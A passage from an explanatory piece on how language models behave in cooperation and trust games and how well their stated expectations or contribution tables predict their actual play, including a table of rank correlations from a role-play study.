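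Za and colleagues also found that models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with copies of themselves. The extra cooperation with copies therefore came from expecting the other's choice to match their own, not from recognising their own kind. Models have this reason to give in a simultaneous game with copies, but not when they fill in a contribution table. A model could therefore give much more in play than its table and its belief imply, even if the table is accurate. Comparing games with copies to games with unrelated models would show how much of the gap arises in this way.

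The same study reports that identical instructions to be "rational" had opposite effects in different model families. A forecast made under one prompt can therefore be wrong under another, and the direction of the error depends on the model.

### What models expect of their own role-play

Researchers could also skip the games and ask a model how it will behave. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this with three older models in the trust game. The first player receives 10 dollars and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player chooses how much to return. The models played the first player as 50 different people, each with an age, education, personality and other traits.

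The researchers separately asked each model how such traits affect behaviour. In one version, the model ranked the levels of a trait, such as age groups, by how trusting it thought people in each would be. A second version added the rules of the game, and a third asked how many dollars each group would send on average. The table shows the median rank correlation, over nine traits, between the resulting rankings and the model's own role-play.

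| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by trust, no rules given | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank by trust, rules given | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate dollars sent, rules given | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game did not make the models better at predicting their own behavior, and for two of them the agreement fell by half. These medians are noisy because most of the traits have few levels. Citizenship, for example, has only two, so its rank correlation can only be 1 or −1. The beliefs in this study are also about the kinds of people the model imitates, whereas beliefs in a contribution game are about what the other players will give. The results therefore do not show that models misjudge their partners.

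When Mannekote and colleagues put a model's own stated expectations into the role-play prompt, some models acted more consistently with them. Similarly, a model that has its completed contribution table in context during a game may follow the table for the sake of consistency. The table and the game should therefore be in separate conversations, or the test will overstate how well the table predicts play.

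The researchers also asked the models to forecast their own moves over several rounds with partners who followed fixed rules, and accuracy tended to fall as the forecasts reached further ahead. To make such a forecast, a model must anticipate its partner's moves, its own replies and the partner's reactions before the game starts. For a contribution table, it only has to give its reply to a given situation. It is probably safer to elicit the replies one at a time and compute the path with a program, as in the settling-point calculation, than to ask the model where the game will end.
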